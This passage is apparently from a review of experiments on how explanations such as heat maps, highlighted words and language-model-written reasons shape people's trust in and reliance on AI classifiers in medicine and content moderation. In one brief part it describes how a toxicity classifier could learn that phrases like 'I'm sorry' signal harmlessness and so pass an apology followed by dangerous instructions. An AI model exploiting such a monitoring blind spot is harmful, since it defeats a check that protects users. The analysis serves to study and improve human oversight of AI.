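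Heat maps also don't help with every kind of mistake. Colin and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary photographs, half of which a classifier had mislabelled. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's labels slightly worse (53% to 54%) than people who had seen labels alone (59% to 62%). The standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heat maps would be useful. How complex a map was, and how hard it was to tell what in the marked area had driven the label, better predicted when maps would fail.

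### Noticing a fault and accepting the model anyway

Reviewers can also notice that a model uses the wrong evidence and approve it anyway. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers give no figures, but the finding is consistent with the dog-breed experiment, in which some participants recommended a model whose heat maps had surprised them. Approving a biased model isn't necessarily a mistake. The model that classified the artificial animals was right 96.7% of the time, and changing an animal's colour reversed its answer in only 7% of cases. A tester might reasonably think such a model good enough, depending on how serious an error would be.

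Technical results also give reason to be cautious about rejecting a model because of a strange heat map. Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tag to hand X-rays and compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Heat maps of a model that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the heat-map method, but those of a model that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On dog pictures, one method scored higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the model that used it (0.71).

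A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag. Clinicians who had often seen heat maps highlight irrelevant objects when the diagnosis was right would have some reason to ignore such highlights. They would then miss the cases where the model was relying on the irrelevant object.

### Getting reviewers to check the evidence

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, whereas doctors in the X-ray experiment ranked heat maps last. The effect of these methods on decisions and over-reliance was unclear. Several studies linked explanations based on examples or named concepts to better decisions, but Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically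 fragile.

A different approach is to tell reviewers what to check. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that named an area to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card had no heat map and gave no diagnosis of its own.

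When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the cards looked at the X-ray for longer than participants without them, and looked back and forth between it and the AI's advice more often. They also seemed less likely to adopt wrong advice without checking it, though Han and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. Looking more doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. Everyone also received the wrong advice on the same six X-rays, so the result may depend on those images.

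Such a card can be useful even if it misdescribes the model's reasoning. A card directing clinicians to signs of pneumonia in the lungs would have been wrong about the age-based model, which used bones, though it might still have led them to the right diagnosis. But it would also have hidden the evidence of bias that the heat map showed, making the hospital less likely to discover that its model was estimating age.

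People who review the model before anyone uses it may be better placed to find that kind of fault. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), researchers told participants about a wolf classifier that had learned to recognise snow, then asked them to mark irrelevant concepts that two image classifiers had used. Participants could inspect up to ten image patches for each visual concept and didn't have to decide individual cases at the same time.

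Another option is to withhold some of the model's answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduced the harm from over-reliance among clinicians but increased false negatives (missed conditions). Withholding answers when the model is unsure would probably not have caught the biased respiratory models, which gave high likelihoods by design.

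Clinicians could also practise on faulty systems. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice and having clinicians make their own assessment before they see the AI's answer. The recommendation is untested. A trial of such training would need to include both sound and biased models, because clinicians who learned only to distrust heat maps would reject more correct labels as well as more wrong ones.

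## Trust in a moderation classifier that highlights the wrong words

The biased models in the respiratory trial gave bad estimates, and showing clinicians heat maps did little to protect them from those estimates. Content moderation can have the opposite problem, where a classifier labels posts well but highlights words with no obvious connection to the label. Moderators may then lose trust in the labels, even though they are as accurate as before.

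### Nine versions of a tweet classifier

Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to imagine that they ran the social media pages of a company with customers aged 15 to 20. Each participant first judged whether 15 tweets were offensive. They then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's label beside each one, so the researchers could see which answers changed. Participants were told that the second set was "very similar" to the first. Finally, they filled in a 19-item questionnaire about their trust in the system. Of the 327 people who took part, 286 gave usable answers.

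The researchers built three classifiers. The first, a neural network, was right 97% of the time. The second, a simpler model that they had weakened on purpose, was right 76% of the time. The third, the network trained on swapped labels, was right 3% of the time. Each classifier had three versions, with no highlights, faithful highlights or unfaithful highlights. Each participant used only one of the nine versions, so about 32 people tested each.

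The unfaithful highlights were four random words per tweet, so how unfaithful they were depended on chance. Each participant saw one of ten sets of tweets. In two of those sets, the random words reproduced the best classifier's label for only 53% of the tweets, about as often as guessing would, but in another set they reproduced it for 93%. Some people in the "unfaithful" groups therefore saw highlights nearly as informative as the faithful ones, which probably reduced the measured effect of unfaithful highlights.

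The table shows average trust and perceived understanding on five-point scales. The last two columns show the share of opportunities in which participants changed their first answer to match the label. These shares correspond roughly to RAIR and 1 minus RSR, respectively.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Perceived understanding | Switched to a right label | Switched to a wrong label |
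|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 19% | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 33% | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 25% | 7% |

### Whether accuracy or explanation quality mattered more

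Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Without highlights, average trust was a full point lower for the least accurate classifier than for the most accurate. Replacing faithful highlights with random ones lowered average trust by at most 0.4 points. No version of a less accurate classifier had a higher average trust rating than any version of a more accurate one.

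But the comparison depends on how much each factor varied, and hardly any company would deploy a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time. In the more realistic range between 97% and 76% accuracy, trust without highlights fell by 0.4 points. Random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier by the same amount, from 2.6 to 2.2. The classifier that was almost always wrong scored 2.0.

Random and faithful highlights both lowered trust in the 97% classifier from 3.0 to 2.7. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a program to reason as they do, and feel let down when the highlighted words look odd. Even faithful highlights can look odd, because the network picks up statistical associations between words and labels. The format may have made this worse, because the system also highlighted four words in harmless tweets, and it is hard to say which four words make a tweet inoffensive.

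For the 76% classifier, only the random highlights lowered trust significantly. Papenmeier and colleagues think the classifier's three or four mistakes per set made people more attentive. They suggest that random highlights then added to doubts people already had, while faithful highlights gave at least some idea of why the mistakes had happened. Both accounts are guesses. Nine versions allow 36 pairwise comparisons, but the researchers corrected for only nine, so some of the differences they mark as significant might not be significant after a full correction.

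Other experiments also suggest that accuracy affects trust more reliably than the style of explanation does. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues had people estimate jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. People trusted the more accurate model more, but human-like explanations had no general effect on trust. By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, a 2025 study of software that helps people optimise a process, found higher scores on a trust-in-automation questionnaire after explanations were added, whatever their format. Familiarity scores also rose, so some of the gain may have come from having used the system for longer.

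People didn't need an explanation to feel that they understood the tweet classifier. The highest score for perceived understanding, 4.1, came from people who had seen only the 97% classifier's labels. They had learned that the classifier was usually right, but not how it worked. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites Byrne's warning that such ratings are unreliable because people tend to overestimate how well they understand a process or device.

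### Less trust in a classifier but more reliance on it

In the 2019 experiment, participants reported the most trust in the 97% classifier when it had no highlights, but they were also least likely to adopt its wrong labels in that condition. They switched from a right answer to a wrong label 6% of the time, compared with 36% for participants who saw faithful highlights. *It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) covers trust, accuracy and explanations at greater length.

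A faithful highlight might have this effect because it marks the words that caused the classifier's error. A highlighted word, such as "killing" in the invented post about the heat, can make a harmless tweet look worse than it did on first reading.

The evidence for this is thin. The 97% classifier mislabelled only about one tweet in each set, so the figures of 36% and 6% come from one decision per person. They represent about eleven or twelve people in one group and two in the other. Papenmeier and colleagues report this difference as significant, but they also describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable. The evidence is weaker still for their claim that people followed faithful highlights more often than random ones (36% against 17%). With groups this small, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 40 percentage points.

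The figures for right labels show more directly whether bad explanations lead people to reject a good classifier's corrections. With both usable classifiers, people were least likely to accept a correction when the highlights were random. They switched to a right label 19% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% for the other versions. Non-experts in the bird experiment responded to mismatched pictures in the same way. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test the difference between random highlights and the other versions. They also did not analyse changes towards right labels as a sign of trust, because someone who switches to the classifier's label when it is right may simply have reconsidered their own answer.

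Even the most receptive groups accepted only a third of the corrections. Some participants may not have considered them corrections. The experiment treated the unanimous judgment of at least three annotators as correct, but a participant who finds a tweet inoffensive can disagree with them without having overlooked anything. Moderation differs from identifying birds, where a species name is right or wrong whatever the reviewer thinks.

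Random highlights also had one apparently useful effect. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the 76% classifier gave the same wrong label, people who saw random highlights switched to the right answer 19% of the time, compared with 9% for faithful highlights and 5% for none. Papenmeier and colleagues count these switches as mistrust.

The classifier with 3% accuracy misled few people, whichever words it highlighted. Papenmeier and colleagues infer that faithful explanations can't make users trust a bad classifier. That may be true when the classifier calls nearly every insult harmless, since its failure is obvious after a few tweets. A classifier that is right 60% of the time would be a harder test of the claim. Participants also rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, although it almost always gave the wrong label and a reviewer who noticed this could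 have reversed every answer.

### Highlights did not help people find misclassified comments

Papenmeier and colleagues focused mainly on trust. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked whether highlighted words help people catch a classifier's errors. They considered an explanation useful only if it led people to overturn wrong labels more often than to disregard right ones.

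Because people disagree about what is offensive, the researchers asked participants to predict other people's ratings instead of giving their own opinions. First, 108 people rated comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with 54 people rating each comment. Another 480 people then predicted what share of a comment's raters had found it toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Each participant judged 48 comments and earned five cents for every correct prediction.

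The classifier was a neural network trained to highlight all the text it classified as toxic. If it classified a comment as harmless, it usually highlighted nothing. Carton and colleagues chose many comments it had misclassified, aiming for an accuracy of 50%, and told participants that the classifier was "not entirely reliable". Its accuracy against the new ratings was only 37.5%, well below that of people working alone.

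| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the classifier | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights, no label | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Label, no highlights | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

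Adding highlights to the label changed participants' accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Carton and colleagues had recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so the highlights almost certainly had no large effect, though a gain or loss of two or three points is hard to rule out. Participants relied on the label with or without highlights. Their accuracy rose when the label was right and fell when it was wrong, and they were as likely to reject a correct label as an incorrect one.

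Highlights changed the kind of errors people made, but the evidence is clear only for people who saw no label. Among them, highlights raised the miss rate for toxic comments by 7.7 percentage points (p = .004) and lowered the false alarm rate by 4.6 points (p = .034). When people also saw the label, highlights shifted both rates in the same directions by only about two points, and neither change was significant.

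Carton and colleagues think readers concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic content elsewhere in the comment. With highlights, people also agreed less with the classifier when it labeled a comment toxic and more when it labeled one harmless, which supports this explanation. Readers can dispute a highlighted phrase, but a comment without highlights gives them nothing to question, even if the classifier has missed an insult.

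Whether such a shift is acceptable depends on how common toxic comments are. Half the comments in the experiment were toxic. Among 1,000 comments with that mix, highlights alone would lead people to miss about 38 more toxic comments and wrongly flag 23 fewer harmless ones. In the full Wikipedia collection, only about 10% of comments are toxic. At that rate, people who behaved the same way would miss about 8 more toxic comments and wrongly flag about 41 fewer harmless ones. A forum that mainly wants to avoid removing harmless posts might accept that trade, but a service for children might not.

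The one clear benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing a label slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to weigh it against their own view, and adding highlights removed the delay. Carton and colleagues point out, however, that moderators with enough time might make better decisions without highlights, because they would have to resolve each disagreement with the classifier by reading the comment.

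### Senseless explanations of an accurate model

Neither moderation experiment asked participants how often they thought the classifier was right. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, using a task in which anyone could check the labels. They showed 60 university students 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. Half the students saw labels that were 95% correct (38 of 40), and the other half saw labels that were 70% correct (28 of 40).

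Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw red boxes marking the areas that had supposedly led to each label. The researchers drew these boxes by hand, placing meaningful ones over features such as the animal's eyes, ears or snout, and meaningless ones over background trees or a nondescript patch of fur. They first had 14 other people rate drafts, then revised or dropped any explanation that too few of them judged as intended.

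Nourani and colleagues then measured how accurate the students thought the classifier was. The students looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

Students who had seen meaningless boxes expected the classifier to get fewer new pictures right than students who had seen meaningful boxes (p < .01) or no boxes (p < .001) did. They also directly estimated its accuracy to be lower than students without boxes did (p < .05). Yet all three groups had seen equally accurate labels and could tell at a glance whether each one was right. The reduction did not depend detectably on whether the classifier was right 95% or 70% of the time, but with ten students for each combination, the study could have detected only a large difference.

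Meaningful boxes did not raise students' estimates of the classifier's accuracy above those of students who saw only labels. Students without boxes already judged the accuracy fairly well, so there was little to correct. In this experiment, much as in the tweet experiment, explanations could lower people's opinion of the classifier but not raise it.

Nourani and colleagues also suggest that understanding how a system works matters more for trust than its record of results. This conflicts with Papenmeier and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy matters most. The cat and dog experiment can't show which matters more, because its analysis used the difference between each student's estimate and the accuracy that the student had observed. Subtracting the observed accuracy removes most of the record's influence on the estimate.

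### Implausible highlights and unfaithful ones

Highlighting random words misrepresents the classifier's reasoning and usually looks senseless too. The tweet experiment therefore can't show which of these problems made people lose trust. In *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis behind the experiment, Papenmeier (2019) warned that designers might build persuasive but untruthful explanations to win trust. The random highlights don't test that danger because they aren't persuasive.

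The other two experiments suggest that people judge a classifier by how its explanations look. The meaningless boxes on the cats and dogs lowered students' opinion of the classifier, even though no real classifier had produced the labels, so the boxes couldn't be faithful or unfaithful. Nourani and colleagues note that a real classifier might well use a patch of grass, and a box around the grass would then be accurate but look meaningless.

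Carton and colleagues tested nearly the reverse case, in which the highlights looked sensible but did not necessarily match the reasons for the neural network's label. In one version of their experiment, a separate, much simpler program highlighted words such as "morons" wherever they occurred. People who saw these highlights agreed with the label 53.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% for people who saw the network's own highlights, and were about as accurate. Carton and colleagues take this as good news for designers, since a simple word list worked as well as a sophisticated method. It also means that a moderation tool could show reasons its classifier never used without changing how moderators behave.

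This comparison is limited because about half the comments had little or no highlighting in any version, since the classifier rated them as harmless, so participants had fewer chances to react to a difference. The researchers also recorded agreement rather than stated trust. But the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people who try to judge faithfulness end up judging plausibility.

### When a loss of trust is justified

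People can trust a system too much or too little. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust, uses Schlicker and Langer's distinction between how trustworthy a system is and how trustworthy it seems. People can't observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as the system's past mistakes and its explanations. Their judgment will be accurate only if the cues are informative and people interpret them correctly. The survey also argues that designers should encourage distrust of wrong predictions and of explanations that expose them, instead of trying to raise trust in every case.

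By this standard, random highlights did not justify less trust in the tweet classifier's labels, though the highlights themselves should not have been trusted. The researchers picked the words without regard to whether the label was right, so bad highlights did not show which labels were wrong.

The questionnaire can't fully separate these two judgments. Some items are about the system's reliability and predictability, but others are about its engineers and the person's general readiness to trust automation. Someone who thought less of the engineers because the classifier highlighted "the" and "on" as reasons would have lowered the score even if they didn't doubt any of the labels. The answers to Nourani and colleagues' question about accuracy are better evidence that bad explanations can make people doubt the labels.

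The participants' doubt was also reasonable given what they knew. They could not have known that a separate random process had chosen the words. As far as they could tell, the classifier used "the" and "on" to classify tweets, and a classifier that did so would probably fail on other tweets.

If senseless highlights accurately show what the classifier relied on, a loss of trust can be justified before the classifier has made any visible mistake. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024) reports that 81% of the harmless answers in its data contained "I'm sorry" and 82% contained "I cannot", so a toxicity classifier could learn to treat these phrases as signs of harmlessness. Such a classifier would score well on similar data, but it might approve an answer that began with an apology and then gave dangerous instructions. A moderator who saw "I'm sorry" highlighted as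 the reason for a "non-toxic" label would be right to worry, even after a long run of correct labels.

The students who saw boxes around trees might have been making the same inference. If the classifier had really used the background, it would generally have been sensible to doubt its accuracy on new pictures. But these new pictures came from the same collection as the old ones, so the classifier's record was still the best guide to its accuracy on them.

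A moderator can't tell these situations apart from the highlights, but the organisation that runs the classifier can check by rerunning it on the highlighted words alone, as Papenmeier and colleagues did. If the label often changes, the explanation method is at fault and the organisation should repair or remove the highlights. If the label nearly always stays the same, the classifier can reach its answers from those words alone, and the moderators' complaints may be the first sign of a fault in the classifier. The check isn't conclusive, because random words also reproduced the label fairly often in that study, so the organisation would need to run the same test on random words and compare the results.

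### Written reasons for moderators

Highlights can show a moderator which words a classifier noticed, but not why they matter. Carton and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their null result, since people could already find the rude words and the hard part was judging how others would take them. A written explanation can at least address how others might react.

*BiasX* (2023) tested this with more than 450 participants, who moderated posts with the help of written explanations of the prejudice a post implied. The explanations helped them detect hard cases of subtle toxicity. But models sometimes missed the veiled prejudice in a post, and their explanations could then be useless or even harmful. The same risk arises when a classifier leaves a toxic comment without highlights, though a sentence saying that a post is harmless may reassure a moderator more than the absence of red text.

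Newer language models write more fluently, so their reasons are less likely to look as silly as random words. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a thesis from LUT University in Finland, eight people rated output for 100 hate-speech classifications. They saw the bare label from a classifier called BERT and three kinds of explanation by a GPT model. The model wrote the first kind without BERT's label, the second using the label, and the third using both the label and scores for how much each word had contributed to it. Participants rated all three kinds above the bare label, which the thesis describes as a pattern of over-trust.

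The stand-alone explanations are the most informative, because they were written without BERT's label and so can't describe how BERT reached it. But a label alone gives no reasons to rate, so it was bound to score poorly on plausibility. There were also only eight raters, and they didn't decide whether to remove any posts. Professional moderators, who apply written rules and usually see the surrounding conversation, might respond differently, but researchers have seldom tested them. Raees and Papangelis classed the participants as novices in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

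## Written explanations in diagnosis, for lay people and for doctors

Two studies published in 2026 tested how diagnostic explanations written by language models affect the people who read them. In a study of skin conditions, the explanations made lay people more likely to follow an AI whether it was right or wrong, and gave family doctors no detectable advantage over seeing the AI's diagnosis alone. In the other study, radiologists diagnosed more cases correctly when a language model set out its reasoning step by step.

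### Skin photographs with four kinds of explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, describes two experiments. In the first, 623 lay people took a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), such as an irregular border or several colours. Each person then looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the spot in each was a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The classifier classified ten of the 12 correctly.

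In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. The classifier was right in about 79% of cases.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One gave only the label and the classifier's confidence in it. The other three explained the label with a heat map, three similar pictures with the same label, or a written explanation.

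GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each photograph with the classifier's label and told it to list the reasons for that diagnosis in a few short points, with no option to reject the label. It had no information about how the classifier had reached the label, so even a plausible explanation could be faithful to the classifier's reasoning only by coincidence. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the spot didn't match the other. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described features that were absent, but often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

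### Lay people followed right and wrong labels more often

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | Label right | Label wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

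These figures come from the preprint. For the published version, Xu put the gain from written explanations at about 13% and the loss at about 21%, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia University's DBMI.

In the researchers' statistical model, written explanations added 5.1 points to the gain from right labels (p = 0.183) and 6.2 points to the loss from wrong ones (p = 0.108), compared with the label alone. Neither difference is significant by itself, but together they widened the gap between right and wrong labels by 11.3 points (p = 0.032), which is stronger evidence that written explanations increased deference. Written explanations did not differ significantly from heat maps or similar pictures for either right or wrong labels.

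More deference still led to better decisions overall, because the classifier was usually right. Judging by the table, written explanations would give lay people higher accuracy than the label alone if the classifier was right in more than about 58% of cases. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Adam Zewe of MIT News that a wrong label hurt people more than a right one helped them, and that they benefited overall only because the team had trained very good models (*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

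Overall accuracy also weights a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, so almost all of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms are useful, but someone with a melanoma may not see a doctor if a fluent explanation wrongly reassures them.

### Weak explanations did not put lay people off

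Three dermatologists rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness, meaning how accurately it described the photograph, and for informativeness, meaning how much it supported a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues classed an explanation as low quality if its average on either scale was below 3, so a low-quality explanation could be false, or true but too vague to be useful. Agreement among the dermatologists was only fair to moderate.

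When the AI's label was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar pictures did, and by about 11 points more than heat maps did. With good explanations, the formats hardly differed. The preprint's text and supplementary table give different p-values for the two gaps (0.011 and 0.002 in the text, 0.041 and 0.020 in the table), but all four are below the usual 0.05 threshold.

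Poor written explanations do not seem to have led lay people judging moles to reject correct labels, as mismatched pictures did for non-experts in the bird experiment. The coefficients in the supplementary table imply that correct labels helped lay people about 10 points more when the written explanation was poor than when it was good. Xu and colleagues did not test this difference, and the good and poor explanations accompanied different photographs, so people may only have had more room to improve on some photographs than on others. The difference does fit the published study's finding, as Zewe reports it, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

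When the label was wrong, good explanations may have been more harmful than poor ones. Lay people lost 12 points more accuracy with good written explanations than with good heat maps (p = 0.033). With poor explanations, the gap was under 5 points and not significant. As in the X-ray study, an explanation of a wrong label could be rated good because it accurately described misleading features, so better writing would not remove this problem.

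### Whether the physicians really resisted wrong labels

Wrong labels changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and were resilient to the AI's mistakes.

However, the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen much. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases and included it among their three answers in 16.1%. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the score. Lay people started at about 70%, so new mistakes lowered their score. Counting how often physicians adopted the wrong label would have been a better test than measuring their accuracy.

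The caution that may have protected physicians from wrong labels also kept them from using many correct ones. With the AI's help, their first answer was correct in about 33% of cases, but it would have been correct in nearly 80% if they had copied every label. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60% of cases, so some physicians apparently listed the AI's suggestion second or third.

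Written explanations raised the physicians' first-answer accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the label alone, 21.6 for heat maps and 21.0 for similar pictures. The 8.1-point shortfall against the label alone could easily be chance (95% interval −20.7 to 4.4), so we can't conclude that adding explanations made the physicians less accurate, but there is no sign that it helped.

To check that expertise accounted for the physicians' behaviour, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called a participant deferential if the participant got every case wrong that the classifier got wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of skin disease, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). Among physicians and students together, the share was 7.3 percentage points lower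 for those who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

This definition does not separate deference from difficulty. A physician who ignored the classifier and was right 11.5% of the time would get both wrongly labelled cases wrong about 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. The definition also makes it less surprising that deferential lay people had been less accurate before seeing the AI (65.8% against 72.5%), because weaker performers are more likely to get both cases wrong even if they ignore the label.

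The bird experiment is firmer evidence that experts resist wrong labels, because it measured whether people kept answers that were right to begin with. But the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the language model contradicted it with a wrong one (an RSR of 64.6%). Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

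### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. When the classifier was wrong, lay people's confidence tracked their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other displays. Zewe describes them as more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had explained the label. That confidence gives them less reason to ask for a second opinion.

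Physicians' confidence, by contrast, matched their accuracy better with written explanations, though it also rose slightly, by 3.5 points. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the classifier was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model and so thought harder about their answers. That is possible, but the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, and the p-value for the higher correlation implies that it comes from only about 26 people.

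### Answering before or after seeing the AI

The before-and-after figures come from participants who were asked to answer before they saw the AI's label. The others saw the photograph and the AI's output together, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the output hidden. Comparing the two groups tests the common recommendation that people should commit to a diagnosis before a machine can influence them.

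Answering before seeing the AI made no detectable difference to the accuracy of final answers. Lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first (p = 0.650), and physicians who answered first were 2.0 points less accurate (p = 0.572).

In the preprint's abstract, Xu and colleagues nevertheless claim that seeing the AI first led to worse results for both groups when the AI was wrong. Their figures are for the share of deferential participants, which rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19.0 points among physicians with written explanations when they saw the AI first. The supplementary material does not describe either increase as statistically significant, and with about 19 physicians per condition, 19 points is three or four people. Xu and colleagues overstate their results by calling them "clear evidence" for having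 clinicians answer first.

Other research doesn't settle the matter. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 experiments published in 2026, found only one that varied whether clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment. Clinicians in that experiment performed better when they saw the recommendation first.

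These results are compatible if seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow it more, whether it is right or wrong. Early advice would then help when the AI is much better than the person and hurt when it isn't. Having people record their own answer first also shows where they disagree with the AI, which a hospital could use to decide which cases need a second reader.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning

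*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested people who knew far more about their task. The participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words.

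One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which in this study both made the diagnosis and explained it. The brief format averaged 63 words and gave a single diagnosis, sometimes with a short reason. A second format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a justification for each. The third, which the researchers call a chain-of-thought explanation, explained one diagnosis step by step in about 189 words.

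Radiologists who saw the step-by-step output were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those with the brief output (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the brief output nor the list was significantly better than no AI. The advantage over the brief output was no longer significant after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience (p = 0.081).

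The table shows how often radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first diagnosis on its list. Spitzer and colleagues call errors in the explanations hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that a language model presents as fact.

| GPT-4's output | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
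|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists were no less likely to accept a correct diagnosis when its step-by-step explanation contained errors. With the other two formats, they followed correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was incorrect. But the cases differ between the columns, and the published percentages imply that the 81.2% figure comes from only two cases.

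Physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) seem to have been less forgiving. They rejected a model's reasoning as circular or hallucinated in 50 cases, and in 49 of those they did not rank its answer first. But they were ranking three answers, so an answer picked at random would have missed first place two-thirds of the time.

### How much of the gain came from better diagnoses

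GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly (80%), compared with 15 for the brief output (75%) and 13 for the first item on the list (65%). The difference between 16 and 15 could easily be luck, but one more correct diagnosis in 20 could raise the accuracy of the radiologists who received it by up to five percentage points.

The published percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists with step-by-step output followed 340 of the 368 correct diagnoses they saw (92.4%), and that those with brief output followed 320 of 360 (88.9%). These correct answers made up 73.9% of all answers in the step-by-step group and 66.7% in the brief group, a difference of 7.2 points that accounts for the step-by-step group's entire lead.

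If the brief output had been right in one more case, and radiologists had followed it at their usual rate, their accuracy would have risen by up to 4.4 points. Better diagnoses by GPT-4 could therefore explain up to 60% of the lead over the brief output. The true share is probably smaller, because some radiologists will have diagnosed that case correctly even though GPT-4 got it wrong. The rest of the lead comes from radiologists being slightly more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

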